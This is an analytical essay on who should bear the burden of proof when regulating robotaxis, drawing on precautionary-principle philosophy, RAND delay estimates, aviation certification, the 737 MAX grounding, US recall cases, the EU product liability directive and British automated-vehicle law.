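The stronger form dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement, in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), no longer limits precaution to serious or irreversible damage and adds that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof".

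The statement does not set a standard of proof. SEHN explained that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its "harmlessness", which no car company could do. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show. A company can meet the burden if it only has to show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

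The strong form also doesn't settle what happens when an activity's supporters can't prove it safe. Sunstein cites a classification by Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, in which two versions of the principle require supporters to show that the activity poses no appreciable risk. If they fail, one version bans the activity, while the other allows it with the best available safety technology. A robotaxi company that failed this test would have to stop under the first version, but under the second it might only have to fit better sensors.

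### Whether the strong form forbids everything

Sunstein accepts the weaker form of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand certainty before anyone regulates them. He objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Keeping robotaxis off the road leaves the driving to people, whose crashes kill about 39,000 Americans a year.

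Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A child hit by a robotaxi would make the news that evening, but nobody could identify the people who would have lived if a fleet had started a year earlier.

As a rule about the burden of proof, though, the strong form of the precautionary principle does not cause paralysis. If the company fails to prove that its robotaxis are safe, they stay parked and people keep driving, since nobody needs to apply for permission for ordinary traffic to continue. Sunstein's objection refutes a different claim, that keeping the robotaxis parked is always the cautious choice.

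In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend the principle against the objection, but first he rejects some easier replies. One is to require a minimum of evidence of harm before the principle applies, but the evidence that a precaution causes harm may meet the same minimum. The evidence that human drivers kill people is stronger than the evidence against any robotaxi. Another reply is to consider only the danger that a precaution is meant to prevent, but Steel sees no justification for ignoring the precaution's plausible side effects.

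His own answer is that a precaution must be proportionate, which he defines by two tests. The first is consistency: the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. The second is efficiency: regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

The Austin school district's request that Waymo stay off the roads before and after school shows how demanding the first test is. Those hours made up roughly a quarter of the week, so the restriction might have cut Waymo's driving in the city by 125,000 miles a month. If people had driven those miles instead, they would have had 0.1 to 0.3 more injury crashes a month than Waymo, depending on which benchmark for human drivers is right.

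Waymo's cars were then committing six or seven school-bus violations a month. The restriction would have prevented more injuries than it caused only if at least one violation in 60 injured somebody, or one in 20 on the benchmark less favourable to human drivers. There are no reports of injuries in the 25 violations, but that rules out only injury rates above about one in nine. National figures on illegal passing suggest that the injury rate per violation is much lower for human drivers, but nobody knows the rate for robotaxis.

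Human drivers injure children too, so if "some evidence of danger to children" is enough to justify the restriction, the same standard also counts against it. A narrower precaution, such as keeping the cars off particular streets when a school bus is due, would give up far less of the safety benefit. It would also pass the consistency test more easily and be more efficient.

According to a critical review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel's version could count the same harm two or three times, because it lets caution influence how scientists assess the evidence, which decision rules governments adopt and which precautions regulators choose. Suppose analysts triple their estimate of a fleet's crash rate to be safe, and a regulator then requires the estimate to be at most a third of the human rate. The fleet must then be nine times safer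 than human drivers, although nobody has argued for that number. The solution is to use the best estimate of the risk and add the safety margin once, openly.

The reviewer also complains that Steel leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" largely undefined. Every road death is irreversible, so a rule that relied on that word alone would cover any vehicle.

### How many lives waiting costs

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known attempt to estimate the deaths caused by delay. Kalra and Groves compared releasing automated cars to consumers when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they tried. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

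These results are not forecasts, because the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). The user supplies those figures, along with the growth in travel and the future safety of ordinary cars, and the model calculates the deaths each year with and without automation.

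RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran. In one, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of all miles driven after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

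A rough version of the calculation assumes 37,000 road deaths a year without automation, linear adoption, and steady improvement in the cars' safety until 2035. Early release saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and late release about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growth in travel, but the ratio is almost the same. Only about 110,000 of the 380,000 extra lives are saved before 2040. The rest are saved later, when the cars are equally safe in both scenarios but those released early have had 20 more years to replace human drivers.

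In this calculation, the cars' safety at launch matters far less than how much they improve. If the first cars were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers but still became 90 percent safer by 2035, early release would save only about 5,500 fewer lives, because few people would own one in the dangerous years. If the cars instead stayed 10 percent safer than human drivers forever, early release would save about 90,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than late release. Cars that never improved would have to be 45 percent safer from the start to match late release.

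The speed of adoption matters just as much. If early crashes frightened buyers and halved it, early release would save about 405,000 lives, practically as many as waiting would. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", even if the car was relatively safe, and thought the right policy lay somewhere between the two extremes. But waiting helps only if it prevents the backlash, and even a nearly perfect fleet can have a horrifying crash. The backlash may also be limited to one company, as in 2023, when Cruise lost its permits and Waymo kept expanding.

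Airbags are an example of a safety technology that fell short of its promise. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, told Congress that NHTSA had predicted in 1977 that airbags would save about 9,000 lives a year. In the years before 2009, they saved 2,000 to 3,000 a year, partly because far more people had started wearing seat belts, so there were fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. Airbags also killed 291 people between 1990 and mid-2008, mostly because they had to inflate hard enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt. Children, older people and small women were especially at risk. Airbags saved many more people than they killed, and they stayed in use despite the backlash, but tests before release had shown neither their true benefit nor whom they would harm.

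The most doubtful assumption in *The Enemy of Good* is that self-driving cars are unlikely to improve quickly without widespread deployment. RAND found that if they could, waiting would lead to few additional deaths. Waymo has since come close to such rapid improvement with a fleet that drives only about 0.006 percent of all American miles. The fleet operates in selected cities, so its record does not show that a car sold for use anywhere could improve as fast. But it weakens the argument for releasing cars widely once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, since a few thousand closely watched cars can apparently provide much of the learning.

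RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report. The possible conflict matters less because readers can change the report's assumptions and see how the result changes.

### A threshold for approval

Suppose that approving a system will save 100 lives if it is safe and cause 900 deaths if it is not, while refusing it changes nothing. A wrong approval is then nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal, so approval is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is unsafe is below 100/(100 + 900), or 10 percent.

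If the evidence supports any value of p from 5 to 20 percent, the burden of proof settles the matter rather than the threshold. Either the company must show that p is below 10 percent, or its critics must show that it is above.

The threshold rises if the regulator can reverse the decision. Suppose the regulator would detect an unsafe system early enough to withdraw it after 300 deaths instead of 900. Approval is then worthwhile whenever p is below 100/400, or 25 percent. This requires the regulator to receive prompt reports and have the power to act on them. A company that hides its crashes, as Cruise did, weakens the case for approving its system.

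A trial can raise the threshold much further. Suppose that a small trial always reveals whether the system is safe. It costs 30 lives if the system is unsafe, and the delay reduces the benefit of a safe system from 100 lives to 80. The trial is worth running if

(1 − p) × 80 > p × 30, so p < 73 percent.

The trial is also better than immediate approval unless p is below about 2 percent. The regulator should therefore run the trial before deciding on nearly any system that is neither almost certainly safe nor probably dangerous.

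Most of that advantage depends on the trial finding the fault. If it misses half of all unsafe systems, and the regulator then approves them, the average loss from an unsafe system is 465 lives (30 in half the cases and 900 in the other half). The trial is then worth running only if p is below 15 percent. A few hundred thousand miles without a crash, for example, is little evidence against a fault that kills once in 50 million miles. Such a trial is much less valuable than it seems, because it makes the regulator confident enough to approve the system without providing much evidence that the system is safe.

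The possibility of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, lowers the threshold. If an unsafe system would kill a million people instead of 900, the regulator should approve it only if p is below about one in 10,000. The danger grows with repetition, since a society that takes a 1 percent risk of ruin a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined. The benefits of the earlier successes cannot make up for ruin, and the society cannot learn from the failure and try again. Sunstein accepts that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected number of deaths is only one.

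Some philosophers would stop using averages altogether in such cases. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) describes the precautionary principle as a rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first, even if that means giving up large possible benefits. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and sacrifices very little, and every alternative risks catastrophe. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy, because most other rules would recommend the same option.

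Robotaxis do not meet Gardiner's conditions. People know a good deal about crash probabilities, and refusing a safe fleet leads to more deaths. A bad software update could cause many crashes in one night, but the company could stop the fleet the next morning. The risk of ruin is therefore a poor argument against robotaxis. Small fleets, quick reporting and safety thresholds that rise as a fleet grows still make sense, because they help keep deployment reversible.

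### Aviation's rule against single failures

Aviation regulators put the burden of proof on the manufacturer before an aircraft carries passengers. The manufacturer must show that any catastrophic failure, generally one involving the loss of the aircraft or many deaths, is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. It must also show that no single fault could cause such a failure, however improbable that fault is. European certification rules have long stated both requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated the ban on single failures as guidance for years, then added it to its general rule on aircraft systems in 2024.

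An aircraft design can be rejected over a fault that will probably never happen, because nobody can test a claim that the fault occurs only once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of flying day and night. The manufacturer therefore has to calculate the figure from assumptions about the parts. If an assumption is wrong, a design with a backup may still save the aircraft.

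Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If two sensors fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit of one in a billion. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from something that affects both, such as ice or a bad batch of parts, the chance is about one in 100 million, ten times the limit. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes as well as add backups.

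Waymo's defence of its school-bus failures amounts to saying that when its cars fail to stop for a bus, they still have a second layer of protection, which is detecting children in the road. In the Dawn Project's test, the Tesla lost both layers. A strict version of the aviation rule would require Waymo to show that nothing could disable both at once.

### From the first 737 MAX crash to the grounding

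The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer can get around the rule by underestimating a failure. Its flight-control software, MCAS, relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classed this failure as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds, so the ban on single failures did not apply. The final report of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

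On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault, and on December 3 it completed a risk analysis, according to FlightGlobal. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the analysis predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told Congress that the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

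The FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could keep flying in the months before a repair, so the risk over those months mattered more than the forecast total of fifteen crashes. The forecast works out at one crash per 14,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, so four months of flying carried about a 1 percent chance of another crash, or 2 percent if the average aircraft flies for only half of the 45 years. A regulator who trusted those figures could defend a short wait, but not an indefinite one.

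The figures depended on a poorly supported assumption. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. If half had failed, the chance of a crash in those four months would have been between 37 and 60 percent. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew regained control, so one of the two crews known to have faced it had failed. Neither crew had seen the directive, which was a reason to test crews who had before assuming that nearly all would succeed.

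On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day, while the FAA told airlines it was still airworthy. On March 12, Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore banned it from their airspace. That evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify doing so. Canada grounded it on March 13, citing satellite data that suggested the flight had followed a path similar to that of the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018. The FAA grounded it a few hours later, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

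The regulators had much the same information during those three days but put the burden of proof on different sides. The FAA wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause before it grounded the aircraft, while the others wanted evidence against a common cause before they let it fly. The second approach was better here because a grounding of a few days is easy to reverse, and investigators were about to learn a great deal from the wreckage and flight data. Both reasons lower the probability of danger at which a regulator should act.

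The MAX's average crash rate also suggested a safety problem. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry estimates of two fatal crashes per million flights for the MAX, compared with one per 10 million for the previous model. Two crashes at that rate imply about a million flights. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights would have been about 0.5 percent.

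The MAX grounding is therefore a weaker precedent for stopping a robotaxi fleet than it first appears. Airlines could replace the MAX with older aircraft that had a better safety record, so grounding it was very expensive but probably led to few deaths. Stopping Waymo's fleet would put passengers back into cars with human drivers, who have more injury crashes.

After the FAA grounded the MAX, Boeing had to prove that the aircraft was safe to fly again, which took 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings of two sensors, so that one false reading could no longer activate it, and the FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020.

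## Who must prove what in law after a failure

Boeing had to prove that the 737 MAX was safe before it could fly again. By contrast, American law lets car makers certify their own vehicles, and a car with a suspected fault normally stays on the road until the government proves the fault exists. Other areas of law put the burden of proof elsewhere because the questions to be decided are different.

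| Legal question | Who has the burden of proof | What they must show | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a US car maker carry out a recall? | The government, but the maker must prove any defence of owner abuse | A safety defect, more likely than not | The product stays in use |
| Must a maker compensate a victim in the EU? | The victim, with help from several presumptions | A defect that caused the damage, to the national standard of proof | The product stays in use |
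| May a vehicle drive itself in Britain? | In effect, the developer | That it can drive safely and legally | The vehicle may not drive itself |
| Was a US safety advertisement lawful? | The government, but the advertiser must already hold evidence | That the claim lacked a reasonable basis | The advertisement can usually keep running |

### The broken wheels

The leading case on recalls is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation, a Corporation, Appellant* (1975), usually called "Wheels", from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned a wheel that General Motors (GM) had fitted to about 200,000 pickup trucks in the early 1960s. Some of the wheels broke, and in 1970 the government directed GM to notify the owners of a defect. GM refused, arguing that owners had broken the wheels by overloading their trucks with campers and other heavy bodies.

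The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner it knew of. Even that was only about one in 540 of the 810,000 wheels. The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. GM wanted to count only failures in trucks that owners had kept within its weight limits.

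The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a product is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes misuse the maker should expect. The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the products sold. Whether it is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, but it does not have to explain why the part failed.

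For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, a significant number of failures creates a rebuttable presumption of a defect. The maker can dispute the number or argue that the failures came from abuse that nobody could have foreseen, but it has the burden of proving that abuse. The court's example was loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, roughly twice its rated weight. Some of the owners' own statements described heavy overloading, so the court sent the case back for trial.

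By then, more than six years had passed since the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had reported an accident to the government. Many of the trucks were still on the road with their original wheels, although the court had made GM tell owners about the case during the company's appeal. Congress gave the government a similar power in 1974, but a maker does not have to pay for repairs until the case ends. The court cited a Senate report in which 75 percent of owners responded to recalls when the maker paid, compared with 7.6 percent in one case where GM would not.

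One failure is not normally enough under the Wheels test. In the Dawn Project's staged test, one Tesla failed eight times on one street, and it is unclear whether a court would count that as eight failures or as one fault that the testers demonstrated eight times. The Wheels court thought Congress cared about how vehicles perform in daily use, and gave less weight to tests by professional drivers on a proving ground.

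### When the event may not be a failure

The government lost a later case because it could not show that the incidents it cited were failures. Drivers of GM's 1980 "X-cars" complained that the rear wheels locked too early under braking and sent the car into a spin. By early 1985, NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable cases. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation. (Two Cases)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit upheld GM's victory in a 113-day trial.

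A broken wheel has plainly failed, but any car can skid, and 82.5 percent of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The government therefore had to show that X-cars skidded when a sound car would not have. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars, including 71 that had drawn complaints, and 528 comparable cars. The X-cars' brakes performed as well as their competitors' or better, and no test reproduced what the drivers had described.

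In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought that a significant number of failures shifted "the burden of proof" to the maker. The D.C. Circuit said more precisely that the complaints had obliged GM to produce evidence, but the government still had to persuade the court that the cars had a defect. Evenly balanced evidence would therefore have favoured GM.

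The case also involved a misleading film. In 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a clip of an X-car spinning out of control, which about 53 million people saw. In the next two weeks, GM and NHTSA received more complaints of skidding than in the previous three and a half years. NHTSA had not told the networks that it had made the car skid on a slippery surface and forbidden the driver to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid. Nobody doubted that an X-car could spin, and the clip did not show that it spun more easily than other cars. NHTSA later adopted a policy of disclosing how it had run a test whenever it released film of one.

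A robotaxi crash, like a skid, may have an outside cause, such as another driver. Driving past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing is more like a broken wheel, because the fault more likely lies in the vehicle itself. NHTSA would probably find that kind of failure easier to prove than an excessive crash rate. It didn't have to prove it in Waymo's case, because Waymo filed its school-bus recall voluntarily.

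### Software faults and good safety records

The Wheels test requires the government to wait for failures. In its guidance on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) says it can act sooner against software, which it treats as motor vehicle equipment. If the agency knows the root cause of a hazard, it considers the software defective even if no vehicle has yet failed on the road.

This goes further than Wheels, where the court held that the government could prove a defect from failures without knowing their cause. That holding does not imply that identifying a cause is enough when there have been no failures. The extension is sensible for software, because every car with the same faulty code shares the hazard. But the guidance is not legally binding, and a court could disagree. A staged test alone does not reveal the root cause, so NHTSA would usually need the company's code or logs.

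A recall also requires the defect to pose an unreasonable risk. NHTSA does not have to wait for an injury, and in its view rarity may matter less when the hazard is severe. It relies on a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires. The D.C. Circuit took a "commonsense" approach to unreasonable risk and concluded that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from such a dangerous part could be too many.

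The D.C. Circuit also rejected a narrower defence in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a case about steering parts in Cadillacs. GM admitted that the parts could break but argued that they did so only in slow manoeuvres such as parking. GM won at trial, but the majority on appeal held that the government should have won without a trial. A partly dissenting judge wanted a new trial, at which GM could try to show that the failures were harmless. Waymo's claim that its cars passed school buses cautiously, with nobody in their path, is a similar defence. It might persuade a court that the risk was small, but it would not show that the software had no defect.

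No court decision described here establishes that a good overall safety record is a defence. GM presented statistics showing X-cars had fewer accidents than various competing models, and the trial judge accepted them as a second reason to rule for GM. The government replied that driver error causes most accidents, so total accident figures would hide a rare fault. The D.C. Circuit called the government's arguments "substantial" and left the question open. The government was right about the statistics, because a rare fault like the hypothetical school-bus defect barely changes a fleet's average crash rate.

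A good record on the particular hazard is a much better answer. Under Wheels, a court can compare a part's failure rate with that of similar parts, and GM won the X-car case largely by testing its competitors' brakes. Waymo could try to show that its cars illegally pass fewer stopped buses per encounter than human drivers do. NHTSA would then have to decide whether a human driver is a fair comparison for vehicle equipment. The GM cases do not settle this, because the comparisons in them were between machines.

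### Europe's presumption for obvious malfunctions

In Europe, one failure may soon be enough to make a company answer for its product in court. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The original wording covered only products launched after 9 December, which would have left those launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

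The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. But the court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose required evidence, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must also presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

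This last presumption comes close to letting one failure shift the burden of proof. The European Union (2024) gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The injured person does not have to find out how many other bottles exploded, as NHTSA might have to under the Wheels test. If the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

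The maker may rebut each presumption, but the directive does not specify how strong the maker's evidence must be. A bottler could try to show that somebody tampered with the bottle or damaged it after buying it. Showing that only one bottle in ten million explodes would probably not help, because buyers do not expect the bottle they get to explode. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this view in 1995 under the older European rules, when it held that a mineral-water bottle with a hairline crack was defective even if the bottler could not have detected the crack.

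Suppose a robotaxi drives through a red light in clear weather and injures a cyclist. A recording of the red light and the collision might be enough for a court to presume that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The company could answer with a log showing that a lorry had pushed its car into the junction. The company's low average crash rate would be a much weaker answer, because the cyclist is not claiming that the fleet crashes often.

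The presumption would help less if the cyclist had appeared suddenly from behind a van. That crash would be more like an X-car's skid, and the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The European Union's reason for the presumption is that proving a defect is a needless burden when its existence is "undisputed". If courts take that word literally, a company could defeat the presumption by disputing the defect. A better reading is that a malfunction is obvious when the circumstances leave no serious alternative explanation. No court has applied the presumption yet.

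If a case is too technical for the malfunction to be obvious, and proof is excessively difficult despite the maker's disclosures, the victim needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it. The European Union notes that national courts often demand a high degree of probability. Suppose a country's courts ordinarily require a 90 percent probability and treat anything above 50 percent as likely. A victim whose evidence makes a defect 70 percent probable would lose under the ordinary standard but would get the presumption under the directive.

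Under the directive, one successful case could help other victims, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This rule suits a fleet running identical software. But a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect, and an update does not by itself show that the previous version was defective. Both limits are sensible, because without them a company would have a reason to delay repairs. These provisions only determine who pays, and none of them gives a court the power to take the vehicles off the road.

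Many EU countries were slow to put the directive into national law. All 27 members had until 9 December 2026, but with less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Sweden will miss the deadline by about three weeks if its law takes effect on the proposed date of 1 January 2027, according to its parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

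A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. If a country is late in passing its national law, judges must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to create a presumption that the existing law lacks. The new laws may also differ between countries. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make it easier for victims to use that presumption, though the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary the wording.

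### Judging the fleet or judging the crash

In most American states, someone who claims a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. For driving software, that can mean hiring experts to examine the code. Two proposals would give courts a simpler question.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that a self-driving car's design should be judged by how the whole fleet drives, because the same system drives every car. If testing before sale showed that the fleet was reasonably safe overall, and the maker warned buyers about the remaining risk, a crash by a fully functioning car would not make the design defective. The maker would still be liable for malfunctions, such as those caused by programming bugs or hacking.

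This would give companies a clear target and keep juries from reassessing the software's design after every crash. But it could protect a company that had left a cheap repair undone. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose remaining victims are all children at school buses. That fleet could pass a test of overall performance even if one line of code would save the children. Geistfeld's exception for malfunctions would apply only if the court called the fault a bug rather than a limitation of the design. That distinction is hard to draw. Waymo's cars drove on after the software determined that they might be blocking the bus, which one engineer could call an error and another a poor design choice.

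A company also cannot drive enough miles before release to establish its vehicles' death rate, as Kalra and Paddock showed. Geistfeld's test would therefore have to rely on simulations, injuries and less serious crashes, which may not reveal an unusual way the vehicles could kill people.

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman propose that the law judge a crash by treating the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a person. The manufacturer would be responsible when the computer breached that duty. The victim would show that a reasonable human driver would have avoided the harm. Lawyers and juries already decide such questions, and they can often do so from a video without seeing any code.

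This rule would not be unfair to a company with a safe fleet. If human drivers caused 100 crashes through carelessness and the robotaxis caused 18 over the same distance, the robotaxi company would pay for 18. It would benefit from its good average by facing fewer claims.

The stronger objection is that a human driver can be too low a standard for a machine. In the Cruise crash, an alert human driver could not have braked in time once the woman reappeared in front of the robotaxi, but the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking immediately. Under a reasonable-driver test, Cruise would escape liability for that impact and be liable only for dragging her afterwards. Widen and Koopman would still allow product-liability claims alongside their rule. She could therefore argue that the braking software was defective, but she would need the experts that their rule was meant to make unnecessary.

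The reasonable-driver test is the better starting point for compensation because it addresses the victim's injury. Geistfeld's fleet-wide evidence is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the design as a whole should be on the road.

### Why courts distrust bare statistics

Geistfeld would let a company answer one person's claim with evidence about its whole fleet. Courts are usually reluctant to decide what happened on one occasion from that kind of evidence alone. In the standard example, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. She cannot identify the bus, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. Most lawyers think she should lose her case against the company, even though she should win if "more likely than not" means a probability above 50 percent.

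In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts woman hit a parked car after a bus forced her to swerve. The defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The state's highest court accepted that the odds might somewhat favour her claim that the bus was the defendant's, but held that this was not enough to prove it.

This reluctance leads to more wrong rulings. In 100 such accidents, a court would be wrong 80 times if it always ruled for Blue, but only 20 times if it always ruled against it. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher defend the reluctance in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Blue would have 80 percent of the buses whether or not one of them had caused this accident, whereas an eyewitness would usually give different testimony if the facts were different. Relying on market share would also weaken the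 incentive to drive carefully, because Blue would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus and its smaller competitor would pay for none.

The same reasons apply when a company offers the statistics in its own defence. Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 82 percent below its benchmark whether or not the car in a particular case had driven carelessly. If a court accepted the average as a defence to every claim, the company would also have less reason to repair its rare faults.

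A low crash rate may not make it less likely that the company was at fault in a given crash. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes and are at fault in 60, while a fleet has 18 crashes over the same distance. If the fleet is also at fault in 60 percent of its crashes, it is as likely as a human driver to be at fault in any one of them. The company would need evidence that it was at fault in a smaller share of its crashes than human drivers are. Swiss Re's insurance data come closer to providing that evidence than crash counts do, because claims depend partly on who was responsible.

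A company's safety record could change a verdict. Suppose a video is five times as likely to look the way it does if the robotaxi was at fault than if it was not. If robotaxis are at fault in 30 percent of such crashes, the video raises the probability of fault to 68 percent and the victim wins, but if they are at fault in only 10 percent, the video raises it to 36 percent and the victim loses. American courts generally do not let a human driver use a clean record to prove careful driving on the day of a crash. It would be odd to give a company that advantage when it also holds the car's logs, which can show what happened.

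The driver in the bus case wants the court to hold Blue liable on the statistic alone, whereas a defendant may only need to leave the evidence balanced. But a victim with no evidence of fault would ordinarily lose anyway, so the company would need its average safety record only against victims who had some evidence of fault.

The objection to bare statistics does not apply when the dispute is about a rate. Statistics bear directly on whether a fleet crashes more often than its competitors, or how many injuries a defect will cause over the next ten years. The tests in the X-car case were useful because the government was trying to prove a defect in the whole model, not the cause of one driver's skid.

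### Permission to drive

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both an individual standard and an average one. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer with these vehicles than without them, which amounts to a positive risk balance.

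The first standard is higher than the average driver's, which addresses a common complaint about Waymo's benchmark. But nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, so a regulator will probably have to count crashes and also compare the software with a model of such a driver in particular situations.

Before a vehicle can legally drive itself under the Act, the government must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally, so in practice the developer bears the burden of proof. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A car that ignored red lights in every test could therefore fail even if it hurt no one, but a single violation in millions of miles would not automatically rule it out. After granting permission, the government needs grounds to suspend or withdraw it.

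The standard is not yet fully in use because much of the system depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

Compensation in Britain is simpler. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the damage, but not that it had a defect or drove worse than a person would have. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to argue about averages and alternative designs, because that dispute is between two companies that can afford experts.

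### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim, such as one about its safety record, before advertising it, under the Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation. If the advertisement claims a particular kind of support, for example by saying "tests prove", the company must have that support. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends partly on what experts would consider reasonable, what it would cost to obtain and how much harm a false claim could do. A false safety claim can get people killed, so the standard should be high.

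The Commission must prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis for its safety claim. It can do this by showing that the company's evidence is inadequate, without proving that the claim is false. A safety claim can therefore be unlawful even if later research shows that it was true.

In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld a Federal Trade Commission decision against the tyre maker Firestone over two kinds of safety claim. Firestone had advertised "The Safe Tire", which the Commission interpreted as a promise that every tyre was free of defects, something no manufacturer could guarantee. Firestone had also claimed that another tyre would "stop 25% quicker", and the Commission found that it lacked adequate scientific tests to support the figure.

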